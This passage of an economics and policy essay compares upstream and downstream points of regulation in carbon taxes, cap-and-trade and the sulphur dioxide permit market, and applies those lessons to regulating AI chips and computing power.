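# Upstream and downstream control points: carbon pricing as a guide to controlling AI computing power

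## How fuels and AI chips reach their users

Upstream regulation places legal duties on firms near the start of a supply chain, while downstream regulation places them near the end, on the firms or people whose use of a product causes the harm. Economists have compared the two for decades, mainly to decide who should pay for carbon dioxide emissions. Governments now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence (AI). They can regulate the factories that make the processors AI systems run on, the data centers that house them, or the developers who use them to build AI models.

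The *point of obligation* is the firm in the supply chain that the law requires to report, pay or hold a permit. That firm is not necessarily the polluter or the one that ultimately bears the cost. For example, a refinery that owes a tax on its gasoline will pass much of the tax on to drivers through higher prices.

### Carbon prices

A carbon price is a charge per ton of carbon dioxide. A government can set the charge directly, as a tax, and let firms and households decide how much to cut emissions. Or it can cap total emissions, issue permits for that many tons and let firms trade them, so that trading sets the price. Either way, a firm has a reason to avoid a ton of emissions if it can do so for less than the going price. Mansur (2012), in *Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy*, therefore treats the tax rate and the expected permit price as the same quantity.

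A power plant that pays for its carbon emissions can respond by generating less electricity, burning a fuel with less carbon, or capturing the carbon dioxide after combustion. Economists call the last of these end-of-pipe abatement. Another example is the scrubbers that remove sulphur dioxide from smoke. If the charge instead falls on coal when the mine sells it, the plant pays the same whether or not it captures the gas, so the charge gives it no reason to install capture equipment. A regulator can restore that incentive with a credit, which is a refund or permit for a taxed input that turns out to do no harm.

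Mansur starts from the view that charging the polluter directly is best, because it leaves open every way of cutting emissions. The argument for moving the charge elsewhere is largely about the number of polluters.

### Gasoline from well to tank

Mansur divides the gasoline chain into six links, with counts from around 2010. Oil companies extract the crude, at that time mostly outside the United States. Pipelines and tankers carry it to refineries, of which the country had about 150. The gasoline travels, usually by pipeline, to about 390 major wholesale racks, the terminals where trucks pick it up for delivery to about 105,000 filling stations. Drivers pump it into more than 244 million registered vehicles. Every link emits some carbon dioxide, but the vast majority comes from vehicle tailpipes.

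A regulator charging for gasoline's carbon where it is emitted would have to monitor 244 million vehicles. It could instead monitor 150 refineries, along with the importers who then supplied about 12% of American gasoline. Monitoring fewer sites reduces administrative cost, which is what regulators and regulated firms spend on measuring, reporting and enforcement. If, for illustration, monitoring cost $100 a year per vehicle and $1 million a year per refinery, the total would be about $24 billion for vehicles and $150 million for refineries. The regulator would lose little by charging at the refinery, because drivers have no practical way to capture carbon from their exhaust, and the gallons leaving a refinery are a good measure of the carbon dioxide that will leave tailpipes. For fossil fuels as a whole, Mansur cites an estimate that a few thousand producers account for 80% of US greenhouse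 gas emissions.

Regulating oil further upstream than refineries would involve more firms, because more firms extract oil worldwide than own American refineries. The convenient point to regulate is therefore partway along the supply chain. That point may change over time, since Mansur expects monitoring to get cheaper and thinks that regulating 250 million vehicles directly could one day be feasible.

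Whichever link in the supply chain the regulator picks, some activity will lie outside the rule. Leakage occurs when the rule increases the regulated activity among firms or countries it does not cover. For example, a domestic carbon price can lead foreign factories to produce and emit more. In reshuffling, production stays the same, but sellers direct their clean goods to regulated buyers and their dirty goods to everyone else. Electricity is prone to reshuffling because regulators find it hard to track power from a particular plant to a particular customer.

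Mansur also warns that "upstream" and "downstream" don't always refer to the same points in a supply chain. In discussions of gasoline, upstream usually means the refineries and downstream the vehicles. In discussions of electricity, upstream regulation targets power plants and downstream regulation targets the retailers who buy their power. A coal plant is downstream of the mine but upstream of the retailer, so readers can't check a claim that upstream regulation is cheaper without knowing which link would be regulated.

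### An AI chip from design to data center

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the leading ones and hire other companies to make them. A fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, produces the logic, the part that does the arithmetic. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic for nearly all of the most advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the logic at high speed.

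A packager then joins logic and memory into a working processor. In today's leading chips, the two sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, estimates that the logic is fabricated about 16 weeks before a chip ships and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before.

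Advanced logic wafers go into phones, personal computers and networking equipment as well as AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four big AI chip designers took only about 11% of the supply in 2024 and 2025, but roughly 80 to 85% of TSMC's advanced packaging, even after the company had expanded it. A separate Epoch AI estimate, by value, puts their share of both packaging and high-bandwidth memory above 90% for 2025. A rule on every advanced wafer would therefore fall mostly on phones and other products, while a rule on advanced packaging would fall mostly on AI chips. As with oil, the most convenient link to regulate may not be the earliest one.

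After packaging, manufacturers mount the processors on boards, build the boards into servers and racks, and ship these to data centers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes this stretch of the chain as much harder to trace because it involves many components and factories spread across Asia, the United States and countries such as Mexico. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) identifies Taiwan as central to advanced fabrication, packaging and server manufacturing, and South Korea as central to memory. A US regulator can inspect a gasoline refinery in Texas but has no such authority over a packaging plant in Taiwan.

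The firm that owns AI chips is often not the firm that uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Developers use chips for training runs, which produce or further train an AI model, and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer users. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference and the rest to research and training. In 2024, most of the research and training share went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that pattern is typical, a law that applied only to final training runs would cover a minority of what the chips do.

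### Measuring computation

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Total FLOP measures how much computation a training run took, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip or data center works. They relate to each other as distance does to speed. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took two weeks to train. Epoch AI calculates that the same run, with the same total FLOP, would take under two hours on Colossus, a much newer supercomputer at the company xAI.

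A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and owners to report computing clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster running continuously at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second would reach the training threshold in a million seconds, a little under twelve days.

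### Burned once, or used for years

An engine burns a gallon of gasoline once, releasing nearly the same amount of carbon dioxide whoever drives the car. A chip can be used for as long as its owner thinks its output is worth the electricity. Epoch AI found that, for the five modern chip designs it could assess, the median time from release to last use in training the largest models of their day was 3.9 years. Epoch AI also argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, so a chip could serve in five runs of that length back to back. It may well be used for smaller jobs afterwards. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta write off their AI hardware over five or six years, according to Fortune (2026), though the same article quotes a critic, Brightman, who thinks the chips stop being profitable much sooner.

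A regulator that controls chips at the factory can learn little from a year's sales of new chips about how much computation will take place that year, because most of it may run on the installed stock, the AI chips already made and in use. A limit on new chips does not reduce that stock, whereas a limit on gasoline starts to restrict fuel use as soon as tanks run dry. The regulator also cannot tell from how a chip is made whether its use will be harmful, since the same chip may be used to translate menus one day and to train a model that worries the security services the next.

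*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares chips to uranium but concedes that the comparison is inexact, because a chip is more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium, and data is the material it processes. In the gasoline chain, a chip is closer to an engine than to a gallon of fuel. A tax on engines by horsepower would show how fast cars could go but not how far people drove them.

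### Why regulators look at computing power

The same paper makes the most influential case for regulating AI through "compute", the field's term for computing power. It compares compute with the other ingredients of AI, mainly data, algorithms and skilled people, and concludes that four properties make compute easier to govern.

The computing power used to train leading AI models is detectable because it takes thousands of chips, housed in buildings that can cover several football fields and use large amounts of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which was large when Sastry and colleagues wrote, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The scale has since grown, and OpenAI reports that its computing capacity reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. However, finding a data center does not show what its chips are computing, and a determined government could hide one underground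 or inside another industrial site. Developers may also learn to spread training over many smaller sites.

Computing power is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut off a user by disconnecting the network or the power. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are almost free to copy once published, and the American government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Control over chips is less effective once a model has been trained, because the model is itself a file. Anyone who steals or downloads it can skip the training and run it on far fewer chips, perhaps a few dozen.

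Regulators can also quantify compute by counting chips and reading their speed, memory and bandwidth off the specifications. These figures are a less certain guide to danger. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and needed fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took. A threshold high enough to exempt ordinary developers would miss a specialized system like this.

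The remaining property is a concentrated supply chain, and later measurements support the 2024 argument on this point. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scores each layer of the industry on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Cloud computing scores 1,410, about the same as a market split equally among seven firms, while advanced packaging scores 8,100. Such concentration can erode, though. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which presents a draft treaty, describes monitoring chip production as quite feasible but notes that China is building its own supply chain.

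Sastry and colleagues also call their approach "upstream", but they mean upstream of the finished AI system and its applications, which includes rules about training runs. Because training runs are downstream of chip fabrication and packaging, the paper's case for governing compute does not by itself favor regulating factories over data centers. The four properties it cites mostly concern how easily a regulator can find, count and cut off chips, and so mostly bear on administrative cost. The case for regulating refineries required low administrative cost, but it also required that gallons sold be a reliable measure of the harm to come. It is unclear whether that case carries over to chip factories, since chips can go on working for years at tasks that nobody has yet chosen.

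## A carbon tax collected at mines, refineries and gas operators

The estimate that a few thousand firms account for 80% of American emissions depends on a count of refineries, gas producers and coal mines. *The Design of a Carbon Tax* (2009), by the economist Gilbert Metcalf and the law professor David Weisbach, includes such a count. They set out to describe an ideal tax on greenhouse gases, leaving the bargaining to politicians. They conclude that the government could tax 80% of US emissions by collecting at fewer than 3,000 points, and close to 90% at a modest additional cost.

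The 80% comes from official statistics. In 2006 the United States emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to about 7.05 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide. Statisticians convert the other gases by their warming effect, so a ton of methane counted as 21 tons of carbon dioxide. Burning fossil fuels produced 5.64 billion tons of carbon dioxide, just under 80% of the total. Petroleum accounted for 34% of all emissions, coal for 29% and natural gas for 16%. The 90% also depends on the authors' judgment of how many of the remaining sources, such as landfills and cattle, the government could reach.

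### Why the tax need not fall on the smokestack

A unit of a given fossil fuel releases the same amount of carbon whenever and wherever it is burned. Metcalf (2019), in *On the Economics of a Carbon Tax for the United States*, treats the carbon dioxide from a ton of coal or a gallon of gasoline as constant for practical purposes. A factory that improves its process may burn less fuel, but each unit it burns emits as much as before. A tax on the fuel therefore works as a tax on the emissions, without anyone having to measure them.

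The regulator has to measure the fuel in the right units. The Carbon Tax Center, an advocacy group, pointed out in a 2007 memo to a member of Congress that a ton of lignite, a low-grade coal, contains about 40% less carbon than a ton of bituminous coal. Per unit of heat, the two differ by only about 5%. The group therefore proposed taxing fuel by its heat content, with a slightly different rate for each grade of coal. A buyer who thought a batch was cleaner than average could pay for a laboratory test and apply for a lower rate.

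Metcalf and Weisbach's other premise is that changing who remits a tax does not change who bears it. A tax of $25 per ton of carbon dioxide adds up to about 22 cents per gallon of gasoline. Suppose that under this tax, ignoring distribution costs, drivers pay $3.10 a gallon and refiners keep $2.88. If refiners remit the tax, they charge $3.10 and send 22 cents to the government. If drivers remit it, refiners must charge $2.88 to sell the same amount of gasoline, and drivers send the 22 cents. Either way, drivers pay $3.10 in total, refiners keep $2.88, and sales and emissions are the same. How the burden is split depends on how readily drivers can buy less gasoline and refiners can produce less.

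The government can then choose where to collect the tax based only on cost and coverage. Collecting upstream leaves fewer firms to audit and usually raises more tax from each for roughly the same paperwork.

Some economists doubt that the two arrangements are equivalent in practice, since people may respond more strongly to a tax they can see. Metcalf and Weisbach cite evidence for this from consumers and from commuters on a toll road. They still expect the effect to be small for carbon, because gasoline sellers would probably advertise the tax, and power companies and industrial users would respond to the price anyway. The point about large users is stronger, as electricity generation alone produced 34% of US emissions. But it depends on state regulators, who set electricity rates in some places and would have to let utilities pass the tax on to customers.

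The equivalence weakens further when the product crosses a border. If one country pumps oil and another refines and burns it, the exporter collects a tax at the wellhead, while the importer collects a tax at the refinery. The governments can undo this difference only by adjusting the tax at the border. Similarly, for an AI chip packaged in Taiwan and used in Texas, taxing the packager or the data center would determine which government got the money.

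### Counting the taxpayers

Petroleum offers the largest savings from upstream collection. There were 146 refineries in 2008, close to Mansur's count, compared with 247 million registered vehicles. Refineries would pay a separate rate on each product, based on its carbon content. Metcalf and Weisbach add that the tax must apply when fuel goes to market, because refineries often swap inventory with each other and the same gallon would otherwise be taxed twice. Under their rules, it must also cover the fuel that refineries burn themselves.

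Natural gas came from almost 450,000 wells, but the 500 largest operators accounted for more than 93% of production in 2006. They already paid severance taxes, which states charge on extracted resources, so they had the records needed for a carbon tax. The government could instead tax the 530 large plants that remove water vapor and contaminants from raw gas. That would cover the small operators and give the regulator a more uniform product to measure, but it would miss gas that enters the pipelines without processing. Metcalf and Weisbach think either choice is sensible.

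Oil and gas pass through a narrow point between many wells and many users, but coal does not. In 2006 the country had 1,438 operating mines, and about 93% of their coal went to power plants, which had 1,470 coal-fired generating units in total. Many plants have several units, so a tax on power plants might have had fewer payers than a tax on mines.

Metcalf and Weisbach still recommend taxing coal at the mines. A tax there would cover virtually all American coal, while a tax on power plants would miss industrial users, who would need a separate tax. Under a tax on power plants, those that burn both coal and gas would also have to file returns, while those that burn only gas would not. Mines release methane as well, equivalent to 58.5 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2006, so the government would want to tax them anyway. These are all reasons of convenience, and Metcalf and Weisbach acknowledge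 that if many power plants began capturing carbon and claiming credits for it, the tax office might deal with about the same number of firms wherever it taxed the coal.

The 146 refineries, 500 gas operators, 1,438 mines and 55 places where gas could cross the border add up to 2,139 collection points. About two-thirds of them are mines, so most of the taxpayers would be in coal, the fuel that gains least from upstream collection.

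Taxing imported fuel would take little extra work. Refineries would pay on foreign crude as they do on domestic crude. Importers of refined products, which then totaled about 3.5 million barrels a day, would pay at the border at the rates already set for each product. Gas arrived through six terminals for liquefied gas and 49 pipeline crossings, all of which a federal commission already regulated. Metcalf and Weisbach would waive the tax on fuel from countries with an adequate carbon price. Goods made with fuel, such as steel and cement, are harder to tax because inspectors cannot see how much carbon went into making them.

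### Credits for carbon that stays out of the air

A tax on fuel overcharges anyone who uses it without releasing the carbon. In 2006, asphalt, plastics, lubricants and other products that Americans made from fossil fuels stored about 240 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent and released 138 million. Asphalt stored all of its carbon, while lubricants stored only 9%.

A government that taxes refineries on their products can leave asphalt untaxed, but one that taxes the crude oil they buy must later refund the tax on the part that becomes asphalt. Winkelman, Hargrave and Vanderlan (1999) report in *Transportation and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Trading*, a study for the US Department of Energy, that crude is easier to track than the many products made from it. They also point out that refiners often don't know whether the carbon in a product will return to the atmosphere. Someone further down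 the supply chain has to provide that information.

Metcalf and Weisbach suggest a credit based on an average for feedstocks, the petroleum and gas that chemical companies turn into plastics and other materials. The Environmental Protection Agency assumed that 62% of feedstock carbon stays in the product. With a tax of $25 per ton, a company would pay $25 for each ton through the price of its feedstock and get $15.50 back. A company whose products store nearly all their carbon would get the same credit as one whose products store little. Metcalf and Weisbach think credits for asphalt and feedstocks might be enough, since lubricants and waxes together stored less than 3 million tons.

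Carbon capture calls for a larger refund, paid to a firm that never remitted the tax. Suppose the tax is $30 per ton of carbon dioxide and a power plant buys coal that will produce a million tons when burned. The mine pays $30 million in tax and, if it can, adds that amount to the price. If the plant captures 900,000 tons and stores them underground, it receives credits worth $27 million. Because the plant owes no carbon tax, Metcalf and Weisbach would let it sell the credits to a mine or refinery that does.

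Metcalf calls carbon capture the one major exception to the fixed link between fuel and emissions. It mattered little in 2009, when no American coal plant captured carbon on a commercial scale, though many already removed sulphur dioxide with scrubbers. An MIT study that Metcalf and Weisbach cite estimated that capture would become profitable at a carbon price of around $30 per ton.

Credits bring back some downstream monitoring, but only of the firms that apply. The Carbon Tax Center preferred rebates to exemptions because a firm that wants a rebate has to prove that its carbon stayed out of the air. Under an exemption, the firm would lower its own tax and the government would have to prove it wrong.

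Whether a fuel can legally be taxed sometimes depends on who buys it. A 1944 aviation treaty prohibits taxes on fuel carried on international flights, and a refinery selling jet fuel may not know which flights will use it. Metcalf and Weisbach consider giving airlines a credit for their international flights, but that would exempt a large source, because international flights worldwide emit nearly twice as much as domestic ones.

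A tax on refrigerants needs credits on nearly every unit. Hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in air conditioners and refrigerators, trap heat hundreds or thousands of times as effectively as carbon dioxide. They escape unobserved through leaks and careless disposal, but only five American companies made them. The proposal would charge a deposit when the gas is sold and refund it when somebody recovers the gas. If the deposit on a car's air conditioner were $1,000 and half the gas had leaked by the time the car was scrapped, the scrapyard would get back $500, so the tax would in effect apply only to the leaked half.

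New deposits would not cover the gases already inside old equipment. Metcalf and Weisbach estimate these at almost 21 billion tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, about three times what the United States emits in a year. They propose paying the refund on this gas too, even though nobody paid a deposit on it, because owners would otherwise have no incentive to prevent its release. A regulator of AI chips faces a similar problem with chips already in use, though it would be paying owners to retire machines that still earn money.

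### From 80% to 90%, and why farms resist the method

Emissions other than carbon dioxide from fuel come from many small sources, but cutting them can be cheap. Metcalf and Weisbach cite a study finding that about a third of the first reductions under a carbon price would come from gases other than carbon dioxide. They would extend the tax to another source only if the gain exceeded the added cost of administration.

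Cement and steel would be easy to add because the country has only 116 cement plants and 23 steel mills. The tax could also cover about 1,800 landfills, where the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a price of $45 per ton would eliminate more than 80% of emissions. Cattle owners would pay a tax per head for the methane their animals emit, with a lower rate for animals on an approved diet. Together with hydrofluorocarbons and methane from gas systems and coal mines, these sources emitted about 620 million tons. If the tax reached all of them, it would cover nearly 89% of US emissions.

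That is the most these sources could add. The authors expect to reach only about three-quarters of the methane from gas systems, for instance. They had no data on the cost of administering a tax on these sources, and they make fairly clear that "modest additional cost" is a guess. Landfills alone would nearly double the number of taxpayers, and the cattle tax would add ranches and dairy farms.

Nitrous oxide from farmland is the largest source they leave out. Farm soils emitted the equivalent of 265 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2006, almost 4% of the national total and more than any other source except fossil fuels. Soil produces the gas naturally, and farmers increase the amount by adding nitrogen in synthetic fertilizer or manure. Emissions also depend on the texture of the soil and on how a farmer irrigates, drains and tills it. Nobody can measure what a particular field emits, so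 a tax would have to use a rough substitute, such as the quantity of fertilizer, and would be accurate only on average.

Synthetic fertilizer accounts for only about 20% of nitrous oxide emissions, and taxing it might also cause new emissions. The tax would encourage farmers to use manure instead. Metcalf and Weisbach note that this would make manure more valuable and livestock cheaper to raise, which could increase emissions from the animals. The number of AI chips sold is a rough measure of harm, more like tons of fertilizer than gallons of gasoline, which closely predict emissions.

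### Earlier proposals and a recent count

American proposals for upstream carbon pricing go back at least to the late 1990s, when the US government was considering emission limits under the Kyoto Protocol. Most used tradable permits instead of a tax, but the choice of which firms to regulate was the same. Tim Hargrave of the Center for Clean Air Policy, a research group in Washington, described an upstream permit system in March 1998. The following year Winkelman and colleagues, including Hargrave, applied it to transport. They counted 175 refineries, 200 oil importers and 875 gas processors and pipeline companies, 1,250 in all, compared with about 181,000 gasoline stations.

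They were less sure that a higher fuel price would push carmakers to develop more efficient vehicles, so they examined a system in which the roughly 50 major vehicle manufacturers would hold permits for the lifetime emissions of each new car. A regulator would estimate those emissions by dividing the car's expected lifetime mileage by its fuel economy and multiplying by the carbon in a gallon. For example, a car that gets 25 miles per gallon and lasts 150,000 miles would burn 6,000 gallons and emit about 53 tons of carbon dioxide. If its owner drove it twice as far, the manufacturer would have bought only half the permits needed.

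Requiring carmakers to hold permits for their vehicles' emissions is a closer model for regulating AI chips at the factory than a gasoline tax is, because a chip is more like an engine than a gallon of fuel. Winkelman and colleagues found that estimates of driving would be less accurate than measurements of fuel, and that permits for new cars would leave out every car already on the road. Holding manufacturers responsible for the existing fleet would fix that gap, but it would charge them for driving they could not control. Winkelman and colleagues preferred permits for fuel producers, with separate efficiency standards for vehicles if lawmakers wanted to guarantee cuts in transport emissions.

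The economists Cramton and Kerr, in *Tradeable Carbon Permit Auctions* (2002; working paper 1998), adopted Hargrave's points of regulation and asked how the government should distribute the permits. Some companies wanted free permits, but Cramton and Kerr argued that fuel prices would rise by the same amount either way, because the cap on emissions sets the price. Free permits would let the companies keep the money an auction would raise, about $125 billion a year at $100 per ton of carbon. They also warned that political pressure to give permits to power companies could push the system downstream, where it would be harder to run and would exempt some sectors.

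With few participants, a large buyer might be able to manipulate the permit price. Cramton and Kerr counted more than 1,700 buyers, and the largest, a coal company, needed only 5.6% of the permits. A permit market among the makers of advanced AI chips would lack the protection of many small buyers, because advanced packaging is close to a monopoly.

*Using Emissions Trading to Regulate U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions* also recommended applying permits to fossil fuels upstream. *A U.S. Cap-and-Trade System to Address Global Climate Change* (Stavins 2007) brought the idea into the debate that preceded Metcalf and Weisbach's article. *Addressing Climate Change with a Comprehensive U.S. Cap-and-Trade System* (Stavins 2009) proposed, as a compromise on free permits, that the government auction half of the permits at first and all of them after 25 years.

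The most recent count comes from the Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington. Tsai (2026) estimates in *Accounting burden in carbon tax, cap and trade, CBAM* that the government could collect a carbon tax at roughly 1,200 sites. The main counts compare as follows.

| Source | Oil | Coal | Natural gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramton and Kerr | 175 refineries | 550 preparation plants | 725 processing plants and 250 pipeline companies |
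| Metcalf and Weisbach | 146 refineries | 1,438 mines | 500 operators |
| Tsai | 132 refineries | 524 mines | about 510 processing plants |

Nearly all of the drop since 2009 comes from coal, as the American industry shrank and mines closed. Cramton and Kerr had a much lower coal figure than Metcalf and Weisbach because Cramton and Kerr counted the plants that clean and sort coal instead of the mines. For coal, as for oil, the convenient place to collect the tax may be one step after extraction.

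Tsai estimates that an upstream tax would cover about 76% of US emissions. A federal permit system for large power plants and factories would regulate at least 8,000 facilities and cover only about 41%. The upstream figure may be somewhat high if the government collects the gas tax only at processing plants. Metcalf and Weisbach cite an estimate that taxing processors and importers would cover about 70% of emissions from gas, because some gas enters the pipelines unprocessed. Based on gas's share of US emissions in 2006, the missing 30% would be about five percentage points of the national total. The government could cover most of that gap by also taxing the larger producers that bypass the plants, but it would then have to collect from more taxpayers.

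## The sulphur dioxide market and the cost of regulating inputs

A ton of a given coal releases a predictable amount of carbon dioxide, so a tax at the mine can replace a tax on emissions. The amount of sulphur dioxide released also depends on whether the power plant cleans its exhaust. When Congress acted to cut sulphur dioxide in 1990, it put the point of obligation at the power plant, and that program is the best-known success of regulation at the smokestack.

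Sulphur dioxide reacts in the air to form sulphuric acid, which falls as acid rain. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) traces much of the problem to earlier regulation. In the 1970s the government limited pollution in the air near power plants, so utilities built more than 400 tall smokestacks, many over 500 feet high. The gas came down as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles away.

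Congress created the Acid Rain Program in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives power plants a limited number of permits, each for one ton. A plant that emits more than its permits allow can buy more permits, install a scrubber, burn coal with less sulphur or generate less electricity. A plant with spare permits can sell them or save them for later years. The first phase, from 1995 to 1999, applied to the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units. From 2000, a cap of 8.95 million tons a year applied to about 3,200 units, nearly all the fossil-fuel units in the continental United States. The program still covered 3,236 units at 1,135 plants in 2023, according to EPA's *Program Basics* (2024).

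### Monitoring the smoke

Coal-fired units have continuous emission monitors, instruments that measure the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the smokestack and the volume of gas flowing through it. Owners record the readings every hour and report them to EPA every quarter. The law set a fine of $2,000 for each ton a plant emits beyond what its permits cover, and Schmalensee and Stavins report that compliance was nearly 100%.

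When a monitor breaks down, EPA's rules require the plant to report substitute figures, which can overstate emissions. The Limestone plant in Texas reported emitting about 17,000 tons of sulphur dioxide in 2025, up from 4,500 the year before. Its owner said that a faulty monitor and the substitution rules had inflated the figure (Reilly 2026, *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*). Owners who must cover such estimates with permits have a reason to repair their monitors quickly.

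EPA's *Acid Rain Program under Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments*, a recent estimate of the program's reporting burden, puts the annual cost to power companies at about $163 million for labor and $123 million for equipment, contractors and other expenses, or about $88,000 per unit. These figures include the cost of monitoring nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide. EPA and the state agencies spend about $4 million, so the companies bear almost all of the administrative cost.

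Most units measure their sulphur dioxide more cheaply than smokestack monitors would. About 460 have a full set of these monitors, while 2,324 units that burn gas or oil can meter their fuel and test its sulphur content instead. Gas contains so little sulphur that this method loses almost no accuracy. In a separate EPA program that covers many of the same plants, 16.4% of units used smokestack monitors for sulphur dioxide in 2023, but those monitors measured 99% of the emissions, according to EPA's *Emission Controls and Monitoring* (2024). EPA accepts fuel measurements where fuel is a good guide to emissions, even in a program that regulates smokestacks.

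### What the program achieved

Sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants fell 36% between 1990 and 2004, from 15.9 million tons to 10.2 million, even though coal-fired generation grew by 25%. Schmalensee and Stavins report that trading cost 15 to 90% less than the alternatives economists compared it with, which would have told plants how to cut emissions. They also cite estimates that the program cost $0.5 billion to $2 billion a year and produced benefits of $59 billion to $116 billion. More than 95% of the benefits came from people breathing fewer fine particles, a benefit hardly anyone had considered when Congress passed the law.

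Some of the reduction would have happened anyway. After Congress deregulated railroads in the late 1970s, shipping low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest became much cheaper. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to this change and two-thirds to the program.

The permit market contributed less to later reductions. In 2008 a federal court struck down a stricter Bush administration trading rule, and the permit price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. By 2012 EPA was selling permits for 56 cents, because newer rules limited emissions state by state and left plants with little use for national permits. By 2022 emissions were 852,000 tons, 93% below the 1995 level, according to EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report Fact Sheet* (2024). The cap set in 1990 is now too far above emissions to limit them. Reilly found that sulphur dioxide from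 coal plants rose by 18% in 2025, to about 705,000 tons, as coal-fired generation grew by 13%.

The 2008 ruling depended on the fact that sulphur dioxide harms people and places downwind, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a plant emits it. The court held that EPA could not ignore where the pollution landed. A uniform charge on coal at the mine would also have failed to account for location, because the same coal does more harm when burned upwind of a large city than at a remote plant.

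### Why a charge on coal would have missed the scrubbers

If Congress had charged mines for the sulphur in their coal, high-sulphur coal would have become more expensive, and power plants would have switched to cleaner coal or burned less. But they would have had no reason to install scrubbers, just as a carbon charge at the mine gives them no reason to capture carbon. Mansur takes the many scrubbers that plants installed under the program as a sign that an input charge might have been quite costly.

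Evidence from the first phase suggests the loss would have been smaller than one would infer from the number of scrubbers. Plants installed scrubbers at about 10% of the 263 units, and these accounted for 28% of the reduction in emissions. Switching to or blending in low-sulphur coal accounted for 59%, and a charge at the mine would have encouraged that too. Congress had also encouraged plants to install scrubbers early, to protect producers of high-sulphur coal, so some of the scrubbers may not have been the cheapest choice. By 2023 about 75% of coal-fired units had scrubbers, but other rules, including limits on mercury, had given plants further reasons to install them.

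### Mansur's model

Mansur models a firm that chooses how much to produce, *q*; how much carbon its fuel contains per unit of output, *F*; and what fraction of that carbon leaves the smokestack, *r*. Its emissions are *q* × *F* × *r*. The same model works for sulphur. Without regulation, the firm has no reason to clean its smoke, so *r* equals 1.

If the government charges τ per ton emitted, the firm pays τ*qFr*. It can lower its bill by reducing any of the three quantities. It will clean its smoke until removing a little more would cost as much as the charge it would avoid:

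−∂*a*/∂*r* = τ*Fq*

Here *a* is what the firm spends on abatement, and the left side is the cost of lowering *r* slightly. If the government instead charges *t* per ton of carbon in the fuel, the firm pays *tqF*. Because *r* does not appear in this bill, the firm gains nothing by reducing *r*. It can still lower the bill by cutting output or buying cleaner fuel.

To reach the same total reduction under the input charge, firms must rely more heavily on fuel switching and lower output, and each additional ton costs more. The extra expense is the cost of forgone abatement. Mansur combines it with three other costs to compare the links in a supply chain:

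total cost of regulating a link = forgone abatement + number of firms × cost per firm + leakage damage + expected losses from credits

or, for link *v*,

AddCost<sub>v</sub> + *l*<sub>v</sub>κ + AddDmg<sub>v</sub> + E[OffLoss<sub>v</sub>]

The regulator should choose the link with the lowest total. Forgone abatement is zero when the rule applies to the link that pollutes, and Mansur expects it to grow the further upstream or downstream of that link the rule applies. The number of firms, *l*<sub>v</sub>, can rise or fall from one link to the next. Leakage damage is the additional output of firms outside the rule, multiplied by their emissions per unit of output and the damage per ton. It is smallest where foreign producers respond least to a higher price.

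For simplicity, Mansur assumes that monitoring costs the same amount, κ, for every firm at every link. EPA's figures show that costs can vary widely even between power plants. Labor to test and maintain the instruments costs about $49,000 a year for a unit with full smokestack monitors and about $3,000 for one that relies on fuel measurements and estimates. Mansur's earlier, shorter paper, *Vertical Targeting* (2010), assumes only that monitoring cost rises with the number of firms, not necessarily in proportion.

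Leaving leakage aside, regulating polluters is cheaper than regulating fuel suppliers if suppliers outnumber polluters and each costs the same to monitor. Coal is close to this case. There were about as many mines as coal-fired generating units, so moving the charge to the mines would have saved little on monitoring.

### Two examples with invented numbers

In the first example, gasoline, monitoring is again assumed to cost $100 a year per vehicle and $1 million per refinery, and capturing carbon from exhaust pipes to save $500 million a year compared with relying only on lower fuel use. Charging at the refinery gives up that saving. It also causes $300 million of damage as foreign refineries expand, and credits for uses such as asphalt lose $50 million because the regulator sometimes overpays. For simplicity, a charge on vehicles is assumed to cause no leakage and need no credits.

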